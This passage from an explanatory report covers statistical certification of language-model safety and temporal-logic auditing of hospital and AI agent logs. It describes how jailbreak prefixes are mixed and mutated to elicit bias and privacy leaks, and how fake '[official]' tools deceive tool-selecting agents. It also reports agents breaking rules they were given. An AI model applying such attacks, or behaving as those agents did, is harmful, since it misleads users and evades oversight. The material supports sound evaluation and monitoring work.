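where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose which j of the n samples fail. This sum shrinks as p grows, because a model that fails often will rarely produce a good record. The Clopper-Pearson method, which dates from 1934, raises p until the sum has fallen to 5%. That value of p is the upper bound. If the true failure rate were any higher, a record this good would have had less than a 5% chance.

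The upper bound is too low only if the tester draws a record with so few failures that, at the true failure rate, records at least that good turn up less than 5% of the time. So whatever the true rate is, the bound is too low in at most 5% of tests. The method finds a lower bound in the same way, using records with at least as many failures as the one observed. A 95% interval with both bounds allows each a 2.5% chance of being wrong.

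Clopper-Pearson intervals are wider than necessary. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends two narrower kinds, Wilson and Bayesian intervals. It warns against the usual bell-curve approximation, whose "95%" intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time at 100 samples. But in the simulations in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), Wilson intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time on average and only 91% in the worst setting. The wider Clopper-Pearson intervals seem the better choice for a certificate, which is meant to guarantee that the error rate never exceeds the stated one.

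### What a clean test is worth

If the tester finds no failures at all, the sum has only one term, and the upper bound is the p for which (1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05. So

`p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)`

With 300 samples, this gives 0.0099, or about 1%. A product that handles a million conversations a month could therefore pass such a test with no failures and still produce about 10,000 violations a month.

| Samples, all clean | Upper bound on failure rate | Violations per million conversations |
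|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 58,000 |
| 300 | 0.99% | 9,900 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 3,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

If a test finds no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of samples, so making the bound ten times lower requires ten times as many samples. A single failure in 300 samples raises the bound from about 1% to about 1.6%.

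Testing several candidates weakens the guarantee. If a developer tries 20 versions of a chatbot's instructions and releases the one with the best record, its record may be due to luck. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) corrects for this by dividing the permitted probability of a wrong guarantee by the number of candidates. With 20 candidates, 300 clean samples then give an upper bound of about 2% on the failure rate, instead of 1%.

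A guarantee also depends on whether one sample is a message or a whole conversation. A guarantee of 99% per message, multiplied over 20 messages, leaves only 82% for the conversation. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) describes this decline and tries to slow it by using the structure of conversations. Sampling whole conversations, as Lumos does, avoids the multiplication.

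Random sampling is a poor way to find very rare failures. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) repeatedly sent one prompt to a model at a moderate randomness setting and saw no harmful answers, so the lower bound on the probability of harm was zero. Their alternative steers the model towards harmful answers and adds up the exact probabilities that the unsteered model assigns to the ones it finds. The total can't exceed the true probability of harm, even if the steering works badly. The method needs access to the model's internal states, and because it gives only a lower bound on harm, it can't show that a model is safe enough.

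### Bias that a benchmark missed

LLMCert-B's main experiments covered nine models, all since superseded. The prompts came from two existing datasets: 250 sentences about professions, which the team asked each model to complete for a man and for a woman, and 48 racial stereotypes that the model could agree or disagree with. The program put the same random prefix before both prompts in each pair. Some prefixes were 100 random tokens, and others were mixtures of jailbreaks, which are instructions written to get around a model's safety training. To make a mixture, the program took one well-known jailbreak, inserted lines from another at random and changed about one token in a hundred. The team also added noise to the jailbreak's internal numerical representation for open models. Each certificate used 50 samples.

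The results for the profession sentences show the share of unbiased answers. The last column gives the average of 250 certificates:

| Model | No prefix | Original jailbreak | Mixtures of jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 100.0% | 41.0% | 22–42% |
| GPT-3.5 | 99.5% | 50.2% | 44–67% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 99.2% | 74.1% | 60–83% |
| GPT-4 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 80–96% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.6% | 99.8% | 92–100% |

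An ordinary benchmark corresponds to the first column of figures, where all five models look nearly perfect. Adding the original jailbreak was enough to expose failures in three of them. GPT-4 is more informative because it resisted the original jailbreak almost every time but failed against some of the variations. On the stereotypes, the variations were sometimes less effective than the original. GPT-3.5 gave unbiased answers 57% of the time with the original and 66–88% with the mixtures.

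The finding about GPT-4 came from the range of prompts, and a plain percentage over the same random mixtures would have revealed it too. The interval only adds a measure of the uncertainty from using 50 samples, which is considerable. A model with no bias detected in 50 samples gets an interval of 93–100%, so Claude's result was close to the best possible, and the test could not distinguish a model that is never biased from one that is biased one time in twenty. Some of the good results came from refusals, which the detectors counted as unbiased. Chaudhary and colleagues concede that a neutral, helpful answer would often be better.

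### Driving questions, private emails and fake tools

With Lumos, the group tested two small models that read images, Llava 1.5 and Qwen2-VL, on simulated driving scenes. Each interval below shows the probability of a correct answer, based on 200 samples:

| Question | Model | Clear weather | Heavy rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a right turn possible? | Llava | 89–96% | 50–62% |
| Is a right turn possible? | Qwen2-VL | 78–88% | 3–10% |
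| Is it necessary to stop? | Llava | 19–30% | 58–71% |
| Is it necessary to stop? | Qwen2-VL | 49–61% | 79–90% |

In the right-turn scenes the road was always clear, so every wrong answer was needless caution, and a model that always said "yes" would have scored 100%. Chaudhary and colleagues nonetheless present Qwen2-VL's collapse in the rain as a critical safety failure. The braking results are more worrying. In clear weather Llava did worse than chance, and in one scene it described the road as clear with a barrier in plain view. However, the braking score combines missed barriers with unnecessary stops, which are very different faults in a car and could have been measured with separate specifications.

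The group's privacy test shows how much the result depends on which event the probability measures. The test used prompts built from the emails of Enron, the collapsed energy company, to check whether a model would reveal a private address after a random jailbreak prefix. For each of 50 prompts, Lumos called *BEAVER* (2025), a program that explores a model's possible answers token by token and progressively narrows the bounds on the probability of a leak. This method works only for safety properties. Averaged over ten specifications, the probability that Qwen3 (4B) would keep the address private was between 52% and 76%, which means at least a 24% chance of a leak. When the group instead sampled one ordinary answer per prompt, the interval was 94–99%.

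According to the BEAVER paper, ordinary sampling reflects the model's default settings for choosing words, while BEAVER's bounds cover everything the model could generate. For a firm that keeps the default settings, the milder figure from sampling is probably the better guide to what customers will see.

A third certification tool from the group, presented in *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh, 2025), tests how agents choose among tools in a registry where anyone can publish. Four models picked a suitable tool from a clean list 71–77% of the time. Then a language model added fake tools with labels such as "[official]" over ten rounds, adapting each time to the agent's last choice. With 1,000 trials per specification, the upper bound on the agents' success rate fell to about 20% in the two hardest specifications. One agent chose a fake called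 "TimeBridge Pro [official]" over a real booking tool in nine rounds out of ten.

The two figures measure slightly different things, because the agent chose once from the clean list but had to choose correctly in all ten rounds of the harder test. An agent with a 75% chance of choosing correctly in each round would get ten independent rounds right less than 6% of the time. But repetition can't explain most of the drop, because the bounds were still 73% and 75% after ten rounds with milder kinds of interference. With the misleading labels, the bound had already fallen to 50% after one round.

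Yeon and colleagues report an upper bound on success to show that a system is unreliable, but a developer who wants to justify a release needs a lower bound.

### Different customers, a different model, a fallible judge

The bound of 10,000 violations a month, calculated from 300 clean samples, assumed that customers write the kind of prompts that the tester drew. If 2% of conversations concern something the test never covered, and the model fails in all of them, the bound rises from 1% to about 3%, or 30,000 violations a month. Drawing more samples from the old distribution would not reveal these failures.

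Chaudhary and colleagues say that the certificates describe average behaviour over the chosen distribution. They do not present their jailbreak prefixes as typical traffic or as the worst possible attack, and they advise developers to build distributions from prompts that are common in their own business. Lumos makes this easier because a developer can change the weights without rewriting the rest of the program, but the developer must then run the test again. Yeon and colleagues likewise say that a new concern requires a new specification and a new run.

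A developer can prepare for changes in the mix of questions by testing each kind separately. An airline could test refund questions and baggage questions with 300 clean samples of each, allowing a 2.5% chance of error for each bound. Both bounds are then about 1.2%, and so is the bound for any mixture of the two. A sudden rush of refund requests would therefore not invalidate the certificate, but a new kind of question would.

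The certificate is also tied to one version of the model with one set of settings. The LLMCert-B team switched off Gemini's safety filters, for example, so their figures describe the model and not the product that Google's customers used. A new version needs a new certificate, which is at least cheap: each one in that study took a minute or two. (An outside auditor also has to establish that the certified model is the one in service.)

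Errors by the judge are harder to deal with. The LLMCert-B team had three people rate each of 490 pairs of answers about professions and compared the majority view with their bias detector. The two agreed in 76% of cases. When the detector reported bias, people agreed 93% of the time, but it caught only half of the pairs that people considered biased. If a detector misses half of the violations, 300 samples without a reported violation would support a bound of about 2% instead of 1%.

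The team replies that the missed cases make their certificates understate the models' bias. That is fair, but it is little help to a developer who wants to show that a model is safe. They also argue that combining many samples smooths out the detector's errors. This works for errors that cancel out, but a detector that misses half of all biased answers will still miss half of them in a million samples, and the interval will narrow around the wrong number.

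*Lumos* treats better judges as a separate research problem and lets developers replace the judge as better ones appear. Yeon and colleagues took the more useful step of measuring how their judge's errors affected their result. People agreed with the judge in 93% of 200 audited cases, and correcting the cases it had wrongly accepted as successes moved the two lowest bounds by at most five percentage points.

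Another weakness of tests that compare paired prompts is that language models often change their answers after irrelevant changes in wording, so a difference between the answers about a man and a woman may not be due to gender. *Compared to What?* (2026) uses harmless paraphrases as a baseline for this reason. LLMCert-B had no such baseline. It also sampled the model's words partly at random, so even two identical prompts could have produced a pair of answers that the detector classified as biased. Running the detector on pairs of answers to the same prompt would show how often that happens.

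## Checking incomplete records against health privacy law

An auditor who reviews a hospital's past disclosures has only the hospital's records and can't run more tests to get evidence, as a developer can before a release. The records may show that the hospital sent a patient's file to a clinic, but not why. The reason often determines whether the disclosure was legal under the Privacy Rule of the US Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), which limits how hospitals, doctors and insurers may pass on patients' information.

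*A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* (Garg, Jia and Datta, 2011) presents an algorithm called reduce for auditing incomplete records. It checks as much of a rule as the log allows and returns a smaller formula containing only what is still unknown. The auditor can run the algorithm again on that formula when more records arrive, or ask a person to settle it.

### Rules about every patient and every message

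Linear temporal logic is a poor fit for privacy law because its propositions are fixed in advance. With one proposition for "file sent" and another for "patient consented", Alice's consent would permit the hospital to send Bob's file. The invoice rule had the same problem, and giving each invoice its own pair of propositions solved it. But a hospital can't prepare propositions for every patient, recipient and message it will deal with.

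First-order temporal logic replaces propositions with predicates, which take arguments, and adds the phrases "for all" and "there is". Datta, Blocki and colleagues, in *Understanding and Protecting Privacy*, illustrate it with a simplified version of HIPAA's requirements. A hospital may send a patient's health information to someone else only if the recipient is the patient's doctor and the purpose is treatment, or if the patient has already consented. In slightly tidied notation:

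```
for all sender, recipient, m, patient, type, time:
    send(sender, recipient, m, time) and tagged(m, patient, type)
    implies
        not health_info(type)
        or (doctor_of(recipient, patient, time) and purpose(m, treatment))
        or there is an earlier time at which
           consents(patient, sender, recipient, type)
```

Here m is a message, and its tags show whose information it carries and of what type. The variable "patient" is the same throughout, so only the consent of the person in the file counts. The formula refers to times directly and compares them, rather than using operators such as "always" or "eventually". Datta and colleagues note that this approach can express everything linear temporal logic can.

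"For all" creates a new difficulty because a program can't try infinitely many possible messages and moments. Garg and colleagues therefore require every "for all" to start with a condition that the program can look up, here the line with "send" and "tagged". The program lists the messages that the hospital actually sent and then reads the tags on each. It couldn't start with the tags, because infinitely many possible messages could carry the tag "medical history". A quick check of the formula before the audit confirms that the program can do all the lookups in a workable order.

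### Turning the law into formulas

DeYoung, Garg and colleagues (2010), in *Experiences in the Logical Specification of the HIPAA and GLBA Privacy Laws*, wrote formulas for all HIPAA clauses that concern the transmission of information. They did the same for the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act (GLBA), which covers financial information. The formulas take up about 120 pages, including legal text and explanations. The full version, *Logical Specification of the GLBA and HIPAA Privacy Laws*, leaves out the other sections of both laws because they don't state operational requirements. For example, it omits a GLBA section under which organisations must develop standards for keeping customer records secure.

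The HIPAA formulas cover 84 clauses: 58 that permit a disclosure, 7 that forbid one unless some condition holds, and 19 exceptions. A disclosure is legal if it satisfies at least one of the permitting clauses and all of the forbidding ones:

`send implies ((permit_1 or permit_2 or ...) and (condition_1 and condition_2 and ...))`

One clause permits disclosures for treatment. Another requires the patient's authorisation to disclose psychotherapy notes, with a few exceptions, such as use by the therapist who wrote them. A hospital that sends the notes to another clinic for treatment therefore satisfies the first clause but may still break the law.

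This structure avoids the mistake in LawBreaker's green-light formula, which turned a permission to drive into a duty. Here the permitting clauses come after "implies" and apply only if the hospital has sent something, so the hospital can't violate them by sending nothing.

Writing the formulas also exposed gaps in the laws. GLBA restricts how a company that receives customer data from a bank can pass it on. As DeYoung and colleagues read the text, the restriction applies only to companies that got the data directly from the bank, so if the first company legally passes the data to a second, the second can send it to anyone.

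HIPAA permits a hospital to give information to a public health authority to control a disease, but DeYoung and colleagues could not find anything in the law on whether the authority may later use it for another purpose. A strict reading would forbid this, which would protect patients better but could cause practical problems. For example, if a doctor sent a blood sample to a laboratory and forgot to list billing as a purpose, the laboratory could not bill the patient. Logic cannot settle which reading is right, so whoever writes the formula has to choose one.

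### A disclosure with no recorded purpose

Garg and colleagues list several things a log may lack: facts that depend on human judgement, events that have not happened yet, facts stored in a database that the auditor can't reach, and past events that nobody recorded. They treat all of these gaps alike by marking each basic fact as true, false or unknown. The three verdicts described earlier were for traces whose future was unknown, but here facts about the past can be unknown too.

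A rule can sometimes be decided even when one of its facts is unknown. For example, "false and unknown" is false whatever the unknown fact turns out to be, and "true or unknown" is true. The algorithm uses this to discard questions that can no longer affect the answer.

Suppose that a hospital sends message M to Dr Lee on 3 March. M carries the tag "Alice, medical history", and the staff database lists Lee as Alice's doctor on that date. The hospital has a complete file of consent forms, with none from Alice. Nobody recorded the purpose of the message. To check this disclosure against the simplified rule, the algorithm works as follows:

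1. It searches the log for disclosures and finds one, from the hospital to Lee.
2. It puts the details into the rule, which becomes `not health_info(medical history) or (doctor_of(Lee, Alice) and purpose(M, treatment)) or earlier_consent(Alice)`.
3. It looks up each fact. Medical history is health information, so the first part is false. Lee is Alice's doctor, so that fact is true. The purpose is unknown, and there was no consent.
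4. It simplifies `false or (true and purpose(M, treatment)) or false` to `purpose(M, treatment)`.

The auditor now only has to ask the hospital whether it sent M for Alice's treatment. If it did, the disclosure was legal under this rule; otherwise, it was a violation. The algorithm also keeps a copy of the general rule that excludes this disclosure, so the next run can check new disclosures without rechecking this one.

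With slightly different records, the question changes or disappears:

| What the records show | What the algorithm returns |
|---|---|
| Lee is Alice's doctor, and she gave no consent | `purpose(M, treatment)` |
| Lee is Alice's doctor, and some consent forms are missing | `purpose(M, treatment) or earlier_consent(Alice)` |
| Alice consented in February | satisfied |
| Lee is not Alice's doctor, and she gave no consent | violated |

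In the last two cases the purpose is still unknown, but nobody needs to find it out. *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* shows that when the records settle every fact that doesn't need human judgement, the result always simplifies to "satisfied", "violated", or a list of questions, joined by "and" and "or", for people to answer. A compliance officer can use this far more easily than the original formula.

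Datta and colleagues suggest that staff could also use the algorithm before sending a file. The algorithm would add the planned disclosure to a copy of the log and report whether sending the file would be legal, illegal, or legal only under certain conditions, which the sender could then check.

Garg and colleagues prove that the smaller formula is equivalent to the original one whether the missing facts turn out to be true or false. But the proof depends on the recorded facts being correct. Senders tag their own messages, and Garg and colleagues acknowledge that a tag may not match the content. If someone tags a medical history as an address list, the algorithm may approve an illegal disclosure. The method also allows unknown facts to become true or false, but it doesn't allow settled facts to change. An auditor who learns that Lee stopped being Alice's doctor in January would have to correct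 the log and go back to the original rule.

### A request with a 30-day limit

Some of HIPAA's rules require several rounds of checking. Garg and colleagues give the example of a patient who asks for her own records. Someone in the records department must reply as soon as feasible, and within 30 days.

In their example, the log has entries on days 1, 3 and 7, and Alice asks for her medical record on day 3. The first run finds the request but no reply, so it returns a duty to reply by day 33. On day 11, Bob from the records department sends Alice a message. The second run finds the reply and confirms that it came from the right department in time. It returns, in simplified form:

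`(contains(M, Alice's record) and infeasible(day 3) and infeasible(day 7)) or another_valid_reply_by_day_33`

A person now has to read the message to check whether it contains the record and decide whether the hospital could have replied sooner. Bob met the 30-day limit but may still have broken the rule by waiting.

The formula covers every logged time from the request up to, but not including, the reply, here days 3 and 7. If a busy hospital logged thousands of events in that time, the formula would contain a separate feasibility question for each. A sensible auditor would answer them all at once, but the program would need a way to group them.

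### How much a program can decide

Garg and colleagues estimate that a program could settle every basic fact in 17 of the 84 HIPAA clauses, and at least 80% of the facts in another 24. The other 43 clauses leave more to people. DeYoung and colleagues had estimated the human effort for each disclosure:

| Effort per disclosure | HIPAA clauses |
|---|---|
| None | 17 |
| A little, by a trained non-expert | 30 |
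| Substantial, by a medical or legal expert | 37 |

Checking a purpose usually falls in the middle group. The last group includes a clause that lets a hospital tell the police about a patient's death if it suspects a crime. No log entry about the death itself can establish whether the hospital had that suspicion.

Even checking the 17 clauses depends on some preparation by the hospital. DeYoung and colleagues point out that every HIPAA clause depends on what a message contains, which a program could not reliably determine from free text. Unless senders tagged their messages or used standard forms, a program could not fully check any of the 84 clauses. The hospital can also reduce the number of questions the auditor has to ask by restricting what its staff can see and do. For example, if its information desk can see only the patient directory and answers only directory requests, the auditor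 doesn't need to ask about the purpose of each disclosure from that desk.

The estimates are counts of clauses, not disclosures, so they don't show how much work an audit would save. A hospital may make thousands of disclosures for treatment and hardly any about suspicious deaths. If so, the amount of work depends mostly on how easily staff can confirm that a disclosure was for treatment. They could record that purpose when they send the file.

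For the questions that remain, Datta and colleagues propose a second algorithm to decide how many disclosures people should inspect and how often. It models auditing as a repeated game against someone who may be trying to break the rules. The algorithm learns from each round and accounts for the audit budget and the losses from violations.

### Faster monitors and European data protection law

Garg, Jia and Datta also implemented reduce. *Policy auditing over incomplete logs* (2011) describes tests on simulated hospital logs, in which reduce was fast enough for practical use. According to Datta and colleagues, its running time grows polynomially with the size of the log.

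The algorithm has to search the stored log again for each past event that a rule mentions. Chowdhury, Jia and colleagues, in *Temporal Mode-Checking for Runtime Monitoring of Privacy Policies*, cut this work with a monitor called précis, which keeps running tables of the facts it will need later, such as who has consented to what. On simulated logs and a selection of HIPAA clauses, précis was 2.5 to 6.5 times as fast as a program very similar to the reduce algorithm. For GLBA, it was at most 1.5 times as fast. The HIPAA clauses suited the method well because the monitor could build tables for seven of their eight references to the past. The tables used at most 2.2 gigabytes of memory.

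However, précis assumes that the log is complete for every moment it covers, so it can't replace reduce when the purpose of a disclosure is missing. A hospital could use précis, which is faster, for clauses that depend only on reliable records and keep reduce for the rest.

Chowdhury and colleagues took the idea of running tables partly from David Basin's group at ETH Zurich, which uses metric first-order temporal logic. This logic keeps operators such as "always" and "eventually" and adds time limits to them. Datta and colleagues report that the group's early monitor could not handle many HIPAA rules because it could not use the result of one lookup, such as a list of messages, as the starting point for another. The group later extended its method to logs that are incomplete or contradict each other. Because reduce allows only one value for each fact, it can't represent contradictions such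 as two databases that disagree about who Alice's doctor is.

The European researchers have also moved beyond simulated data. In 2019, Emma Arfelt, David Basin and Søren Debois expressed parts of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in this logic and found violations in a company's logs. François Hublet, Basin and Srđan Krstić have since worked on web applications that enforce GDPR rules as they run.

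## Auditing the logs of language-model agents with temporal logic

A language-model agent's log may leave out very little and still be hard to audit, because it can run to hundreds of steps of text, of which only a few matter to any one rule. Alamdari and colleagues built TRAC (Temporal Rule Assessment and Compliance) for such logs. It uses a language model to label the steps and a logic program to check their order. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, describes a tool called TemporalGuard that divides the work in the same way to check chat conversations against safety policies.

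The usual alternative is an LLM judge, a language model that reads the whole log and identifies which rules the agent broke. In Alamdari and colleagues' tests, small models that only labelled events for TRAC matched or beat much larger models used as judges.

### Rewriting the rule after each step

TRAC's logic program uses a technique called progression. After each step in the log, it rewrites the rule into a new rule for the remaining steps. The program splits the rule into what must be true now and what must be true from the next step on. It checks the first part against the current step's labels, and the second part becomes the new rule.

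| Formula | What is left after the step |
|---|---|
| a proposition p | "true" if p holds at this step, otherwise "false" |
| `not a` | the opposite of what is left of a |
| `a and b` | what is left of a, and what is left of b |
| `X a` | a |
| `G a` | what is left of a, and `G a` |
| `F a` | what is left of a, or `F a` |
| `a U b` | what is left of b, or (what is left of a, and `a U b`) |

The last row reflects the two ways "a until b" can hold. Either b is true now, or a is true now and "a until b" holds from the next step on. The verdict is "satisfied" if the whole formula simplifies to "true", "violated" if it simplifies to "false", and "undecided" otherwise.

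Suppose that a shop's agent takes an order, ships the product and only then collects the money. The rule is `(not ship) U paid`:

| Step | Event | Calculation | What is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | order | `false or (true and ((not ship) U paid))` | `(not ship) U paid` |
| 2 | ship | `false or (false and ((not ship) U paid))` | `false` |
| 3 | pay | none needed | `false` |

At step 1 the agent has neither shipped nor received payment, so the rule carries over unchanged. At step 2 both halves of the calculation come out false, so the verdict becomes "violated". The payment at step 3 can't change this, because once the rule has been reduced to "false", it stays false at every later step. The corrected version of the rule, which allows for customers who never pay, also becomes false at step 2.

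Progression resembles the reduce algorithm for hospital logs, which also returned a smaller formula. The formula from reduce mostly listed unknown facts about past disclosures, while the formula from progression lists what must happen in the rest of the log. For example, take the rule that every invoice is eventually paid, `G(invoice implies F paid)`. After an invoice arrives, what is left is

`F paid and G(invoice implies F paid)`

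The first part is the open debt, and the second is the original rule, which still applies to later invoices. A payment removes the first part. (A second invoice would add another copy of `F paid`, so the program has to merge duplicates to stop the formula from growing.)

Any monitor that uses the three verdicts leaves this rule undecided forever. Fischer (2025), in *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems*, proposes replacing the verdict with a prediction and a confidence score. An auditor with a finished log can simply read the formula left after the last step. If it still contains `F paid`, an invoice is unpaid.

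### Witnesses and resets

TRAC supports each verdict with a witness, a short record of how the log led to that verdict. Whenever a step changes the formula, TRAC saves the step number, the input and output, the labels and the new formula. In the shipping example, step 1 left the formula unchanged, so the witness contains only step 2, with the call to the warehouse, the label "ship" and the formula "false". An auditor of a 400-step log may therefore have only a few entries to read, and can check whether the language model labelled those steps correctly. A witness is less helpful if the model missed an event, because that step may have no entry.

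The basic algorithm reports at most one violation per rule, because a formula stays "false" once it becomes false. A variant called TRAC with Reset restores the original rule after each verdict and starts a new witness. An auditor can then count how often the agent broke a rule, and one wrong label no longer determines the verdict for the whole log. Alamdari and colleagues call this monitoring for "reasonable compliance".

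However, resetting changes the meaning of some rules. Suppose that the shop does everything properly and the log reads order, pay, ship. The payment satisfies `(not ship) U paid`, so the program restores the rule, which now forbids shipping until there is another payment. At the next step the agent ships the product, and the program reports a violation that never happened. Whoever writes the rule can prevent this with a proposition that stays true once the customer has paid:

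`G(ship implies already_paid)`

This version can be violated but never satisfied, so the program resets it only after a violation. Before writing the formula, the auditor has to know which variant of TRAC will run.

### Progression compared with automata

The monitors described earlier, by Bauer and colleagues, translate a rule into an automaton before reading the log. Alamdari and colleagues prefer progression because it keeps each rule in its original form. The program can report which rule the agent broke, and an auditor can add or remove a rule without rebuilding anything. People can also read the leftover formula, and a version of TRAC that intervenes while an agent runs can add it to the agent's prompt as a reminder.

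The disadvantage is that progression sometimes misses a verdict that the log has already settled. Suppose that an agent must eventually email the manager after a refund and must also never email the manager. After the first refund, what is left includes

`F email and G(not email)`

No future can satisfy both parts, so the correct verdict on the combined rule is "violated". But progression processes one step at a time, and as long as the agent sends no email, progression leaves the formula unchanged and reports "undecided". Bauer and colleagues' automaton would detect the contradiction immediately. Alamdari and colleagues cite an argument that such cases rarely occur in real specifications. That may be true of a single rule from a careful engineer, but a company's policies come from several departments, so auditors should probably check them for conflicts before they start.

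Alamdari and colleagues prove that any definite verdict TRAC gives is correct. The proof assumes that the labeller never assigns a wrong proposition or misses a relevant one.

An auditor can also test the logic program by running another one on the same labels and comparing the results. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) did this for a different monitor, using 18 traces of simulated medical evacuations. The monitor found violations of the ordering rules at six points in time, and the independent program MonPoly found the same six. Since the two programs agreed and the monitor processed each event in microseconds, labelling accounts for nearly all the processing time and most of the risk of error in a system like TRAC.

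### Three simulated environments

Alamdari and colleagues tested TRAC on logs from three simulated environments, in which language-model agents had to complete a task while following a list of rules:

- In a logistics puzzle, the agent had to deliver 20 packages by truck under 27 rules. For example, it had to deliver package 2 before package 1, and could load a package only into a free area.
- In a text-based cooking game, it had to prepare a meal under four rules. One required it to examine each item in the step after taking it. Another allowed it to take the knife only if it would cut something within four steps.
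- In a simulated science lab, it had to use a thermometer under five rules. For example, it had to measure a substance's temperature before putting the substance in a box.

The agents sometimes broke rules they had been given. The team compared four ways of finding these violations. The first was an LLM judge that received the log and the rules in plain English and had to state which rules each action broke. The second judge also received one to three examples for each rule. The third received the examples and a correct list of the propositions that were true at each step. The fourth was TRAC with Reset, using a language model as the labeller.

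They measured each method by its F1 score, which combines two rates. Precision is the share of reported violations that are real, and recall is the share of real violations that the auditor reports. Suppose that a log contains ten violations and an auditor reports eight, of which six are real. Precision is 6/8, or 0.75, and recall is 6/10, or 0.6. The formula is

`F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)`

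which gives 0.67. Plain accuracy would be misleading here because most actions break no rule. An auditor who never reported anything could be right about 95% of the actions, but their recall would be zero.

Averaged over 40 runs, TRAC had the highest F1 scores in all three environments. The models ranged from Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and TRAC with small labellers did better than the largest judges. Giving the third kind of judge the true propositions did not reliably improve its score, so its main problem was drawing wrong conclusions about the order of events rather than failing to recognise individual events.

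If this holds up, a firm could audit its agents without paying for the most expensive models. An earlier workshop version of the paper, *Auditing, Monitoring, and Intervention for Compliance of Advanced AI Systems*, presents the methods as useful to small and medium-sized firms with little AI expertise. Such a firm would still need someone who can write the rules in temporal logic or check a program's translation of them.

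### How labelling errors add up

Alamdari and colleagues also measured how often each labeller was right about individual propositions:

| Labelling model | Logistics | Cooking | Science lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.78 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
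| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The paper describes the models as highly effective labellers, but that overstates their accuracy on the logistics puzzle, where more than a fifth of the labels were wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only one percentage point higher there than the much smaller Qwen 2.5 7B, so using a stronger model barely helped. The prompt may be part of the problem. The labeller has to decide whether a given action satisfies a proposition, but it can't tell from the words "load package 7 into area 2" whether area 2 was free unless it knows what the agent did earlier.

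Even with 98% accuracy per label, a labeller has only about a 36% chance (0.98<sup>50</sup>) of labelling a 50-step log without error, assuming one label per step and independent errors. With five labels per step, the chance is below 1%. An accurate labeller can also miss rare events. If an event happens once in 50 steps, a labeller that always answers "no" is right 98% of the time but never finds it.

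The independence assumption is crude, since a model that misreads a phrase once will probably misread it again. Many errors also don't affect the verdict. Under the shipping rule, for example, labelling errors after the payment don't change the result. A rule such as "never drop anything", from the cooking game, is much more sensitive to them. If the labeller wrongly reports a drop at 2% of steps, TRAC with Reset will report about ten false violations in 500 steps.

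Ferguson, Logan and Standefer (2026), in *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification*, offer a more systematic way to study which errors matter. They define four kinds of damage to a trace on its way to a monitor: an event can disappear, change into another event (as when it is mislabelled), swap places with its neighbour, or appear twice. Their logic can express whether a given rule is immune to a given kind of damage.

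Logging errors affect the rules in this section differently. If the log records a payment twice, the verdict on the shipping rule stays the same, but if it swaps the payment and the shipment, a properly handled purchase looks like a violation. The rule that the agent must examine an item in the step after taking it is more fragile. If the log records "take" twice, the step after the first "take" is not "examine", so the monitor reports a violation. An auditor who expects duplicate records could avoid "next" and require the agent to examine the item before it does anything else.

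### Where language models lose track of order

To find out why the judges failed, Alamdari and colleagues tested language models on artificial logs that needed almost no interpretation. Each step was a sentence about a random animal, shape, colour and number, such as a red oval with the number 19 next to a deer. Because the details were random, a model couldn't guess the next event from experience, the way it might guess that a payment follows an invoice. Half the logs satisfied the rule, so random guessing would give 50% accuracy.

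The simple rule required an event A and, at some later step, an event B:

`F(A and X F B)`

The complex rule was a tree of such sequences. After the first event, either of two events could come next, then either of two more, and so on for four levels, which gave 16 permitted paths to the same final event.

The team first varied the distance between the events from 1 to 1,000 steps. On the simple rule, smaller models began to fail at a distance of about ten steps and fell almost to chance, while the leading models stayed accurate. On the complex rule, the leading models also got worse as the distance grew. The team then asked the models about 1 to 20 rules at once, and finally put several animals and shapes into each step as distractions. In both tests, smaller models again failed on simple rules and leading models on complex ones. Rewording the rules in more precise English, or adding the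 LTL formula, did not reliably help.

These tests don't fully separate the possible causes. The logs grew longer along with the distance between events, so a model may have struggled with the length rather than the distance. The test with several complex rules has a similar flaw, because the distance between events also rose, from about 23 steps with one rule to 117 with five. The results also limit the case for TRAC, because the leading models handled a single simple rule well even over long distances, and most business rules in this report, such as "payment before shipping", are closer to that rule than to a tree with 16 paths.

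Alamdari and colleagues did not run TRAC on the artificial logs, because it makes no mistakes when the labels are correct. A few lines of ordinary code that searched for A and then for B would also make no mistakes, but the models in these tests could not write or run code.

### Weaknesses of the comparison

A more basic problem with the audit experiment is that its answer key came from TRAC. The team decided which violations were real by running TRAC with Reset on perfect labels. This is reasonable as far as the logic goes, since the formulas have an exact meaning, but it also means that any oddity in a formula or in the reset procedure counted as correct. The TRAC auditor shared any such oddities, while the judges, who read the rules in English, did not.

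This could matter for the rule that a package "should be loaded into a truck at most once". Suppose the formula uses a proposition that is true only at the moment of loading. The second loading breaks the rule and the program resets, so it treats the third loading as a first and finds another violation only at the fourth. A judge who follows the English would report the second, third and fourth loadings, and would lose points for the third. Agents may rarely have loaded a package three times, but answers from human auditors would have shown whether such differences affected the scores.

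Some of TRAC's advantage may also come from dividing up the work rather than from the logic. Its labeller answered questions about one action at a time, while a judge had to check every action in the log against as many as 27 rules in one response. A judge that checked one rule at a time would have been a stronger baseline.

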